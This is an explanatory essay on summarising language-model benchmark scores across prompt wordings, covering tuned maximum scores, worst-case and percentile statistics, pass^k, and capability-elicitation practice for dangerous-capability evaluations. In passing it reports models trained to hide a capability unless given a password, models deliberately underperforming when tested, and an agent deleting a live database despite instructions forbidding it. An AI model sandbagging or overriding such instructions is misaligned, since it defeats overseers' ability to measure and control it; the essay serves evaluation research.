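| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 |

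Rerunning a model can change some answers, but this accounts for little of the change seen after a prompt edit. In one check, rerunning the same prompt changed the result on 1 of 42 format-rule items, while editing the prompt changed 10 for the same model and task.

The hearsay task also shows that validation scores can greatly overstate the gain from tuning. GPT-4.1 Mini started with a one-sentence instruction to decide whether the statement was hearsay. The optimiser replaced this with a six-step legal procedure, and accuracy on the 25 validation items rose from 76% to 96%, but the number of correct answers on the test items rose only from 35 to 36. Across the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items.

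A company launching a new product can go by the tuned score alone, because it has no earlier answers to break. If the product is already in use, customers rely on answers the old prompt got right, and a new prompt that fixes eight kinds of query but breaks six may cause more complaints than it prevents. The company then also needs to know how many kinds of query the new prompt fixes and how many it breaks.

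### Whether tuning still pays with reasoning models

If tuning helps mostly by getting models to reason, it should help less with models that already do. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, with a test set of 559 chess puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote about 1,500 tokens per move, did not improve on average with any optimiser, and adding solved examples lowered its score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Muse Spark 1.2, which wrote about 8,200 tokens per move, did not improve significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which wrote about 14 tokens per move, gained the most, from 26.3% to 33.9%. That moved it from third place to first, though its lead over Muse Spark's best result (32.7%) is small enough to be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini also answered in about a dozen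 tokens but did not improve significantly.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain from four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model. Their three business tasks had only about 20 test examples each, but they got the same result on 190 graduate-level science questions, where one optimiser made 28 attempts and accepted none. They argue that a better prompt can correct a misunderstood instruction or a badly formatted answer, but can't supply knowledge the model lacks or make room for an answer that is cut off. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15 and no optimiser could raise it.

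A result with GPT-6 is a reason not to dismiss tuning. On a financial analysis task where a more restricted search had found no improvement, an optimiser that freely rewrites the prompt after reviewing failures raised GPT-6's score from 0.70 to 0.84. Part of the new prompt restated the grading rules, which the optimiser had inferred from the feedback. Without that part the score was 0.81, so 0.03 of the 0.14 gain came from matching the grader. A developer should count that 0.03 only if customers want what the grader rewards.

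Tuning also helps when a model cannot easily guess what the task's creators want. In *FLARE* (2026), the best of four optimisers raised GPT-5.1's accuracy at labelling emotions in short texts from 37.5% to 52.7%. Such labels depend on the conventions of the people who assigned them, which a prompt can explain. For prompts that contain up to twenty instructions, Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found that an automatic rewrite recovered up to 11 points for weaker models but made almost no difference to stronger ones.

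For a strong reasoning model on a task with a clear right answer, one well-written shared prompt may be close to the best available. A developer can't be sure of this in advance, but can test it for a few dollars a run.

### Objections

A comparison of tuned scores is fair only if every model gets a similar amount of tuning. A laboratory could spend a week tuning the prompt for its own model and test a rival's model with the default prompt, and the gap in scores would then be partly due to the tuning. Aali and colleagues warn of this kind of gaming and suggest that leaderboards report how much searching went into each prompt.

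Equal budgets don't fully solve the problem, because optimisers suit some models better than others. In the chess study, the optimiser SIMBA raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score by 7.6 points, while another, GEPA, raised it by 0.7. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gain was 1.8 points with GEPA and 0.5 with SIMBA. In *FLARE*, the gain for GPT-5.1 ranged from 1.3 to 15.3 points depending on the optimiser. A tuned score therefore measures the model and optimiser together. This is less of a problem for a company that tests with the optimiser it will use in production than for a public leaderboard, whose readers will use many different ones.

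Prompts tuned for one model may also stop working when the developer switches to another. Lesort and colleagues tested tuned prompts on models they weren't made for. In 49 such pairings, the tuned prompt beat the new model's baseline in 31, did worse in 16 and made no difference in two. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain, worsened results on five of the seven other models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving a tuned prompt to another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. But *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a study of replacing models in working products, found that a prompt tuned for Claude 3 Haiku worked well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and that further tuning did not clearly improve it.

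One of the chess results, however, shows that a model's tuned score can be lower than the score it would get with some other prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with a prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a much weaker model, but 16.3% with the prompt from the best optimiser run on DeepSeek itself.

Sometimes a model changes even though the developer has not switched to another. Yang and Li saw the score of one unchanged prompt on the science questions fall from about 0.87 to 0.65 within 48 hours, apparently because the provider had altered its service. The score later recovered. That prompt had not been tuned, so the risk applies to AvgP and any other score as well. With a tuned prompt, the developer may also have to redo the tuning. A company that replaces its model every few months should therefore include the work of retuning when it compares models, or favour a model that does well on an ordinary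 prompt.

People who type into a chatbot don't tune their prompts, so MaxP overstates the performance they will get. Even in a product with a fixed template, the developer controls only the text around the customer's message. One customer writes "my parcel never came" and another writes three paragraphs about the courier, and the template has to work for both. A tuned score predicts the product's performance only if the validation and test items resemble the messages customers send, including the badly written ones.

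## The case for the best result as a capability ceiling

The best score also matters when a laboratory wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Before releasing a model, for example, the laboratory may want to claim that it can't carry out a serious cyberattack. That claim covers every prompt anyone might write, including prompts from people who want the attack to succeed, so a single prompt that works refutes it, however many others fail.

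Suppose the scores of models A, B and C in the worked example are success rates on a dangerous task, and the laboratory has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 0.80. All three models have an AvgP below that threshold, but A and C reach it with their best templates. An attacker would look for the best template rather than settle for a random one, so the average understates the danger from both models.

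### Claims of inability and claims of reliability

Write $S(p)$ for a model's score with prompt $p$, and $t$ for the score that matters.

| Claim | Condition | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do X | $\max_p S(p) < t$ | One prompt that scores $t$ or more |
| The model reliably does Y | $\min_p S(p) \ge t$ | One prompt that scores below $t$ |

Both claims are about all prompts, but the first depends on the best result and the second on the worst. A cautious reader looks at the worst result when a low score means harm, as with medical questions, and at the best result when a high score means harm, as with cyberattacks. Some tests need both, such as a test of finding flaws in software. A company that wants to check its own code should worry that the model will miss some flaws, while a regulator should worry about how many it could find for an intruder.

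### Why the best observed score is not a ceiling

Evaluators only ever try some of the possible prompts. They also have more than prompts to vary. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other ways to improve a model's performance after training, such as giving it a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. The general name for this effort is *elicitation*. Let $E$ be all the methods anyone could use and $T$ the methods the evaluators tried. Then

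$$\max_{e \in T} S(e) \le \max_{e \in E} S(e)$$

The left side is the best observed score, and the right side is what the model is capable of. A high observed score shows that the model can do the task, provided the success is genuine, but a low score doesn't show that it can't, because the method that works may not be in $T$.

Even a long run of failures leaves room for success. If a team makes $n$ independent attempts and all of them fail, the highest success rate per attempt that is consistent with this at 95% confidence is

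$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 300 of a team's attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1%. If the public then makes 10,000 similar attempts, that rate would produce about 100 successes. The bound applies only to attempts like the team's own, so a better method could succeed more often.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured how much elicitation can raise a model's score. It ran GPT-4 as an agent, using software that let the model take one action after another, on 195 tasks such as repairing a server or answering hard science questions. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5% of tasks. The version released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same simple software. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and had the agent generate eight possible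 actions at each step and take the one that a second model rated highest. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, though the increase from 30% was not statistically significant.

An evaluator who tested only the raw model would have reported 5%, although the model could reach at least 30%. The smaller second gain suggests that elicitation is harder once a developer has trained a model well. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it lacked full access to the model.

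On newer models, the prompt can matter less than the software around the model. The research group Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a range that noise could explain on a test of 198 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, switching the agent software changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. MaxP over a hundred templates could therefore be well below what a model can do with better tools. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

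### How evaluators turn a lower bound into a ceiling

Nobody can test every method, but a laboratory may only need to rule out success by a certain kind of attacker. The argument in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is that a test team can stand in for that attacker. Let $A$ be the methods available to the attacker. If the team's methods are at least as good, then

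$$\max_{e \in A} S(e) \le \max_{e \in T} S(e) \le \max_{e \in E} S(e)$$

The team's best score is then an upper bound on what this attacker can achieve, but still a lower bound on the most anyone could get the model to do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the terrorists likely to act alone and are probably more skilled. The argument fails when the opponent is the whole community of machine-learning researchers, since no test team can match everyone who might later publish a better method.

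Evaluators therefore have to show how hard they tried. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) divide the tasks into a development set, on which evaluators improve the agent, and a test set, which they save for the final score. If they have several versions of the agent, they use the one that performs best. They then sort its failures by cause. *Spurious* failures have an easy, general fix, as when a bug cuts off the instructions. *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a technical concept. *Tradeoffs* are failures that are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause trouble on another.

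Work on the development set can stop once the evaluators have dealt with every spurious failure and all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five biggest causes is enough. If a spurious failure occurs on the test set, the evaluators may fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Counting failures as successes would inflate the score on a leaderboard, but it is the cautious choice when estimating a capability ceiling. METR acknowledges, though, that it can overstate capability if evaluators classify real failures as spurious.

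The evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and don't expect another team to do so. METR concedes that this is not proof, since a team that tried 100 strategies might find a large gain within a week. It recommends checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try, and by comparing later agents' performance with the evaluators' projection. METR had not tested the whole procedure when it published the guidelines, and described them as reasoned guesses.

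A safety margin allows for the gains that others may find later. If the best observed score is $M$ and the margin is $m$, the laboratory can claim that the model is below the threshold only when $M + m < t$. A small margin in success rate can be a large one in capability, as the scoring formula in the evaluation protocol of METR (2024) shows. The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, and each level covers tasks about four times as long as the level before. Adding up the agent's average success rates over all the levels gives $L$, and the agent's time horizon in hours is

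$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

If better elicitation raised the success rate by 0.1 on each of five levels, $L$ would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double. In 2024 METR thought that a horizon under one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely. An agent that scored 40 minutes would have been under that limit, but with better elicitation it would have scored 80 minutes and exceeded it.

### What regulators and laboratories require

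The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the Code, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

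Signatories agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and to put at least as much effort into elicitation as likely misusers of the model could. They must also test the model with the tools it is expected to have in use. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must add a safety margin for under-elicitation and tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's performance. They must also give the office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that it can look for signs of weak elicitation.

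The Code does not set the size of the margin. Its elicitation rules do not require either the maximum or the average score, so two signatories could follow them and report quite different statistics.

Companies' own policies are similar. Of the twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), seven address elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic commits to showing that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results from a model, and Microsoft also scales its effort to the resources of the attackers it considers. Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what its models can do. Finding those bounds requires an assumption about who will use the model and how hard they will try.

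### Best prompt or best attempt

A "best result" can be the highest average score or the best single attempt. METR's protocol uses the highest average. Evaluators choose the best version of the agent, run it on each task, and average the scores if there are several runs. To claim with 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, they keep running the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, correcting for the choice of when to stop. Otherwise, they treat the model as above the threshold.

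Another statistic, *pass@5*, counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, while *mean@5* is the average success rate over the five. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its expected mean@5 is 20% but its expected pass@5 is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that use pass@5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a coding benchmark in Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 uses mean@5 instead. The average makes sense there because a customer wants to know how often the model's code will be good enough.

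For a dangerous task, the right score to report depends on whether the attacker can recognise success and can try again after a failure. Someone who wants a working program can run all five versions and keep the one that works, so pass@5 is realistic. If checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work, or one failure would alert the police, the average is closer to the real risk. The item-level best case also becomes more realistic when checking is easy, because the attacker can reword every request until something works.

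### How much effort is realistic

A maximum can overstate the practical risk. If fifty specialists spend a month getting a model to complete a task, their success doesn't show that a teenager could do it in an evening. In principle, a good solution is to match the test team to a particular attacker, as the EU Code and Microsoft do. The AI Security Institute describes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. An evaluator could therefore report one maximum for novices and another for a well-funded group.

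The meaning of a best score also depends on which version of the model was tested. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. The best score of Mythos 5 is relevant to what someone who stole the underlying model could do with it, but it overstates what the public can do with Fable 5 as long as the safeguards hold.

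A model can also succeed at a test task without making an attack easier. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A low best score from a strong team is good evidence that the model would not help much, but a high one is weaker evidence that it would, since novices might have done as well without the model or might fail at a step the test left out. When a model crosses an early-warning threshold, METR often advises pausing and running better tests before taking expensive precautions.

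Some high scores are wrong because the model had memorised the solution or the scoring program had a bug. A developer that wants a low score has a motive to dismiss successes on these grounds, so METR tells evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a task.

### When to stop

Testers can always try another prompt, but they may prefer not to. A laboratory has an incentive to tune its prompt too much when competing on a leaderboard and to stop early when trying to show that its model is harmless. The suggested limits on effort are practical and don't come from measuring when further effort stops improving the result. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars, and the Code's 20 business days are also about a month.

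Evaluators can at least test their methods on a model whose ceiling they know. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out by other means. If a method fails to recover a capability that evaluators know is there, they have reason to distrust it on a model whose capabilities they don't know. Such tests also help with models that deliberately underperform when tested, a risk that signatories of the EU Code must minimise. Taking the maximum over more wordings won't reveal a capability that the model hides under all of them.

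No stopping point is final, so the remaining option is to test again. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared requires a new comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Retesting works while the company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can add safeguards or withdraw access if the new score is too high. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, a later test can reveal the danger, but the company can't take back the copies.

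## The case for the worst case: claims of reliability and safety

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can't tune the prompt, because an optimiser needs many questions with known answers and they have only one question, whose answer they don't know. Cao and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect users to master prompt writing. Users will choose whatever wording comes naturally, and some natural wordings work badly. If a company promises that its model answers such questions reliably, the promise has to hold even for people who happen to choose those wordings.

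The minimum also gets around AvgP's dependence on how common each wording is among real users. Whatever the users' shares $w_i$ are,

$$\sum_i w_i S_i \ge \text{MinP}$$

because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. In the worked example, model B's MinP is 0.66, so its users can expect at least 66% correct answers under any mix of the five templates. Model C has a higher mean, but the most it can guarantee in this way is 30%.

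### When failures cost more than successes gain

The fact that a failure can lose far more than a success gains doesn't by itself justify worst-case scores, though people often defend them this way. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $1.50. If the five templates are equally common, model C earns 0.724 − 0.276 × 1.50 = $0.31 per question and model B earns $0.25. C would still do better than B if a wrong answer cost $100, because it makes fewer errors overall. Larger losses raise the accuracy a model needs to be worth using, but as long as the losses simply add up, the mean is the right score to compare.

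The argument is stronger when the losses fall on particular people. A user who always uses C's worst template loses $0.75 per question, and other users' gains don't compensate that user. With B, even a user who always uses the worst template gains $0.15 per question.

Reporting the worst case also works when no number of successes can make up for a failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. This approach comes from fields such as aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. But that target limits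 how often disasters happen and doesn't require the worst imaginable flight to end well, so it is closer to a very low percentile than to a minimum.

Models can also make more errors where errors do the most harm. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, tested six models on 2,069 clinical questions and found that performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. They weighted the questions by severity and gave no partial credit on absolute prohibitions, such as codeine for children. Such weighting addresses the problem without using the worst-case score.

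### The worst wording of each query

Cao and colleagues made the first full case for reporting worst-prompt performance. They started from TinyAlpacaEval, a small set of user requests that stands in for a larger benchmark, and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request. People checked every paraphrase and corrected any that had lost the meaning or read unnaturally. The wordings differ a good deal, and turning one into another requires, on average, word edits equal to about 72% of its length.

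Seven models answered all eleven wordings of each request. The score is a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, so 50 means the two models' answers are equally good. For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest, mean and highest of the eleven scores, then averaged each over all requests.

| Model | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2b | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 |
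| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 |
| Mistral-7b | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 |
| Llama-2-7b | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 |
| Llama-2-13b | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-70b | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 |

Gemma-1.1-7b scores higher than Llama-2-70b on average and with the best wordings, but 0.65 points lower with the worst. Cao and colleagues give no error bars, so the 0.65-point gap could easily be due to chance. It is more certain that Gemma's 7.5-point lead with the best wordings disappears with the worst. Moving from the 7b to the 13b version of Llama-2 raised the average score by more than 4 points but did not improve the worst score.

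These are item-level worst cases, which are far harsher than the score of the worst template. Users of Llama-2-70b should not expect a score of 9.38, because they would have to choose the worst of eleven wordings for every request to get it. If they chose wordings at random, the chance of doing so on just two requests would be 1 in 121.

For a single request, though, somebody may well use the worst wording. One request in the benchmark asks whether an email with the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" is spam. Given the original wording, Llama-2-7b answered that the email probably was spam and scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the request was paraphrased, it answered that the email did not appear to be spam and scored 0.0005.

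The worst wording was almost never the same for all seven models, and even the three Llama models shared one for only about 2% of requests. A given model's worst wording was also hard to predict, whether from the probability the model assigned to the prompt, from its internal activity, or by asking it which of two prompts would produce the better answer.

A developer can still raise the worst score without knowing which wording is worst. Cao and colleagues had each Llama model read all eleven wordings and choose each word by averaging its predictions over them. The answer is then the same whichever wording the user typed, so the worst, average and best scores are equal. For Llama-2-70b that score was 31.36, which is 2 points above its old average and 22 above its old worst. The method takes several times as much computation, so it hardly seems worth using if judged by the average alone. It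 did less well with Llama-2-13b, whose score of 17.26 was well above its old worst but below its old average.

Faghih and colleagues provide item-level worst cases for newer models. On TruthfulQA, they counted the questions each model got right under every wording. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Right under every wording | Average | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
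| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 31.9 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B, reasoning | 61.5 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning | 69.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 |

Letting Qwen-3 8B reason before answering raised its average score by 22 points and its worst-case score by 30. With reasoning, this small model scored slightly below GPT-4.1 on average but above it in the worst case. The comparison is rough because the models were scored on different numbers of questions (405 for GPT-4.1 and 262 for Qwen-3 8B with reasoning). But these worst-case scores are easier to interpret than win rates. If the paraphrases are sound, then for about four questions in ten, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer or no answer to at least one ordinary wording.

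### Success on every attempt

A model can also fail because of bad luck with the same prompt. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a statistic for this called *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It is the opposite of pass@k, which requires only one success. If the model succeeds on $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

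$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

or in words, the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. With 7 successes in 8 attempts, pass^2 is 21/28 = 0.75, pass^4 is 35/70 = 0.50 and pass^8 is 0.

High success rates shrink quickly when every attempt has to succeed. A model with a 90% chance on each attempt has a chance of

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

of succeeding eight times in a row. To raise that to 90%, it would need to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts.

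In *τ-bench*, the model acts as a service agent for a shop or an airline, talks to a customer played by another language model, and has to leave the company's database in the correct state. GPT-4o, then the best model tested, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was higher because GPT-4o got some easy tasks right nearly every time.

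Two models with the same average can therefore have very different values of pass^k. A model with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%. One that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%.

This happens with current models too. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results for eleven models on auditing tasks, with eight attempts at each task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

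| Source | Model | Single attempt | All attempts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 8 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 8 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% | 8 |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | 8 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 8 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 20 |

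GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average on the auditing tasks, but Kimi K3 did not pass any task all eight times. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest average of the eleven models but ties for third place on pass^8. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the business tasks but can be trusted with few of them. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores also fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts had to pass instead of just one.

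Some answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and for these there is *worst-at-k*. OpenAI used it in HealthBench (2025), which scores replies to health questions against criteria written by doctors. An evaluator generates several answers to each question, draws $k$ of them at random, keeps the lowest score and averages over questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), which used ten answers to each of 74 dental cases, writes this as

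$$\text{worst@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{s \,\in\, \text{Sample}_k(R_j)} s$$

where $M$ is the number of cases and $R_j$ is the set of scores for case $j$. Suppose nine answers to a case score 0.8 and one scores 0.1. The expected worst-at-1 is the mean, 0.73. A draw of five answers includes the bad one half the time, so worst-at-5 is 0.45, and worst-at-10 is 0.1. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k.

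Published figures for the same $k$ are not always comparable. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training methods, draws the $k$ answers with replacement, so the same answer can come up more than once. For a problem with 7 successes in 8 attempts, this gives $(7/8)^8 \approx 0.34$ at $k = 8$, whereas the formula in *τ-bench* gives 0.

### Why repeated attempts don't test the wording

Both statistics come from repeated runs of the same prompt, whereas Cao and colleagues vary the prompt. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt might answer the spam question correctly in the original wording and wrongly in the paraphrase. Its pass^8 on the original would be 100%, but anyone who typed the paraphrase would get a wrong answer. *CARM* warns against reading its worst-of-k scores as robustness to changed or adversarial inputs. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking agents, notes that pass^k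 gives the probability that $k$ new attempts will all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same. A new wording changes the set-up, so pass^k measured on the original does not give that probability for the paraphrase.

*τ-bench* falls in between. The agent's instructions and the customer's brief stay the same, but the simulated customer words its messages differently in each run. These differences may cause some of the failures, though the score doesn't show how many.

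A company that wants to promise success every time, however people ask, has to test different wordings and run each one repeatedly. With eleven wordings and eight runs of each, that comes to 88 runs per item.

### One bad paraphrase

With 240 templates, each one contributes 1/240 of AvgP, but MinP depends entirely on the lowest-scoring one, which may be faulty. When Mizrahi and colleagues checked their automatic paraphrases, they found that 10% to 16% were wrong. At that rate, 240 unchecked templates would include 24 to 38 bad ones, and the lowest score would probably come from one of them.

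The item-level worst case is even more exposed, because every item has its own paraphrases and a single bad one can turn the item into a failure. The human check of Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases left 2% to 8% in doubt, depending on the benchmark. If each of ten paraphrases has an independent 2% chance of being faulty, then

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

of items have at least one faulty paraphrase, and at 8% the figure is 57%. Faulty paraphrases at the 2% rate could lower the average by at most 2 points, but they could lower the worst case by up to 18.

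Even strict checking can miss faulty rewrites. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests whether models attend first to a living being or to an object, had one model rewrite 285 prompts and two others judge each rewrite separately. Of these rewrites, 262 satisfied both judges on four criteria, including equivalent meaning and natural English. The researchers then read 50 rewrites and found no change of meaning. That result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a fault rate of nearly 6%. Such a rate matters little in a study with one rewrite per prompt, but with ten per item, up to 45% of items could contain a faulty one.

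Faghih and colleagues also repeated their validation with several stricter judges, and their conclusions held. However, real users make typing errors and leave words out, so a worst-case score based only on paraphrases that pass a fluency check may overstate the model's reliability.

Ambiguous tasks cause the same problem for pass^k. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o conversations from the shop tasks and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's brief, which they fixed. For the airline tasks, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists ambiguous descriptions and answer keys that contradict the airline's policy, and Princeton now uses a cleaned subset.

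### How often the worst case happens

Worst-prompt performance is a lower bound only for the wordings tested, although Cao and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on what a model will do. An untested prompt may score lower, just as one may exceed a measured capability ceiling, and the worst observed score tends to fall as evaluators add paraphrases. A model that answers all eleven tested wordings of a question correctly could still, at 95% confidence, fail on up to 24% of similar wordings.

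The minimum also doesn't show how many people it affects. Model C's MinP is 0.30 whether a fifth of its users write like the bad template or one in a million do. In the first case, the company should fix the problem before release. In the second, it might reasonably accept the risk for a recipe assistant, though perhaps not for one that advises on drug doses. A low percentile partly solves this problem because it corresponds to a known share of prompts, and one faulty paraphrase among a hundred barely changes it. But that share is of the prompts tested, not of the people who use the model.

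## The case for percentiles or the whole distribution

An evaluator who has run a hundred templates can publish all hundred scores in a small table and let readers choose the statistic they need. A developer can take the maximum, and a consumer group can take a low percentile. If the evaluator publishes only the average, readers who need a different statistic have to repeat the runs.

For this reason, Polo and colleagues want evaluators to estimate the whole distribution of scores. They use the 5th percentile to represent performance for unskilled users, the median for typical performance, and the 95th percentile for experts.

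These readings are rules of thumb. On average, the best of $n$ randomly chosen templates beats a share $n/(n+1)$ of all templates, so anyone who tries 19 and keeps the best can expect to reach about the 95th percentile. An expert with an optimiser may do better. A beginner who picks a template at random has at least an even chance of matching or beating the median and will do worse than the 5th percentile less than 5% of the time, so the 5th percentile understates a typical beginner's score.

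A published distribution also lets readers check whether a benchmark's official prompt is unusual. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, checked this for six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They ran each model with about 40 prompts on each of 11 datasets. For most of the models, the official score tended to be above the median. For three models from the BGE family, it was below the median on some tasks. Their official prompt was an instruction about searching for relevant passages, even when the task was to classify tweets by sentiment, and a more suitable prompt usually gave a higher score.

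### How many prompts a low percentile needs

With 20 or fewer templates, the 5th percentile is simply the minimum. An evaluator who wants to say something about the worst 5% of a larger population of wordings needs more. The chance that $n$ random prompts all miss the worst 5% is $0.95^n$, so a 95% chance of including at least one requires

$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

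or 59 prompts. For the worst 1% the number is 299.

A sample that includes one bad prompt can still give an inaccurate estimate of the 5th percentile. With 100 random prompt templates, the fifth-lowest score will fall between about the 2nd and 10th percentiles of the larger population 95% of the time. This error matters little if the low scores are close together, but a lot if a few templates do far worse than the rest.

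Too few items can also distort the percentiles. Let $\theta_i$ be the true success rate of template $i$, and $S_i$ its score on $J$ items. If the answers are independent, then, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, point out,

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_i) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)]}{J}$$

The second term is noise, which can spread the scores even when wording has no effect on the model. The model in the earlier example, with a 0.70 chance of success on each of 100 items, would have 5th and 95th percentiles of about 0.62 and 0.78. A reader might mistake this for a 16-point gap between beginners and experts. With 10,000 items, the apparent gap would shrink to about 1.5 points.

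### The average of the worst prompts

A percentile shows where the low tail of the distribution begins but not how bad it gets. In the worked example, model C's 40th percentile is 0.80, and it would still be 0.80 if C's bad template scored zero. The *tail average* takes this into account. It is the mean score of the worst share $\alpha$ of prompts, and in finance it is called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest as $S_{(1)}, S_{(2)}, \dots$,

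$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} S_{(k)}, \qquad m = \lceil \alpha I \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing among a model's possible responses, uses this formula for the worst 10% of prompts.

The worst 40% of five templates are the two lowest. Model A's are 0.40 and 0.58, which average 0.49. The other shares work the same way:

| Worst share | A | B | C |
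|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (MinP) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
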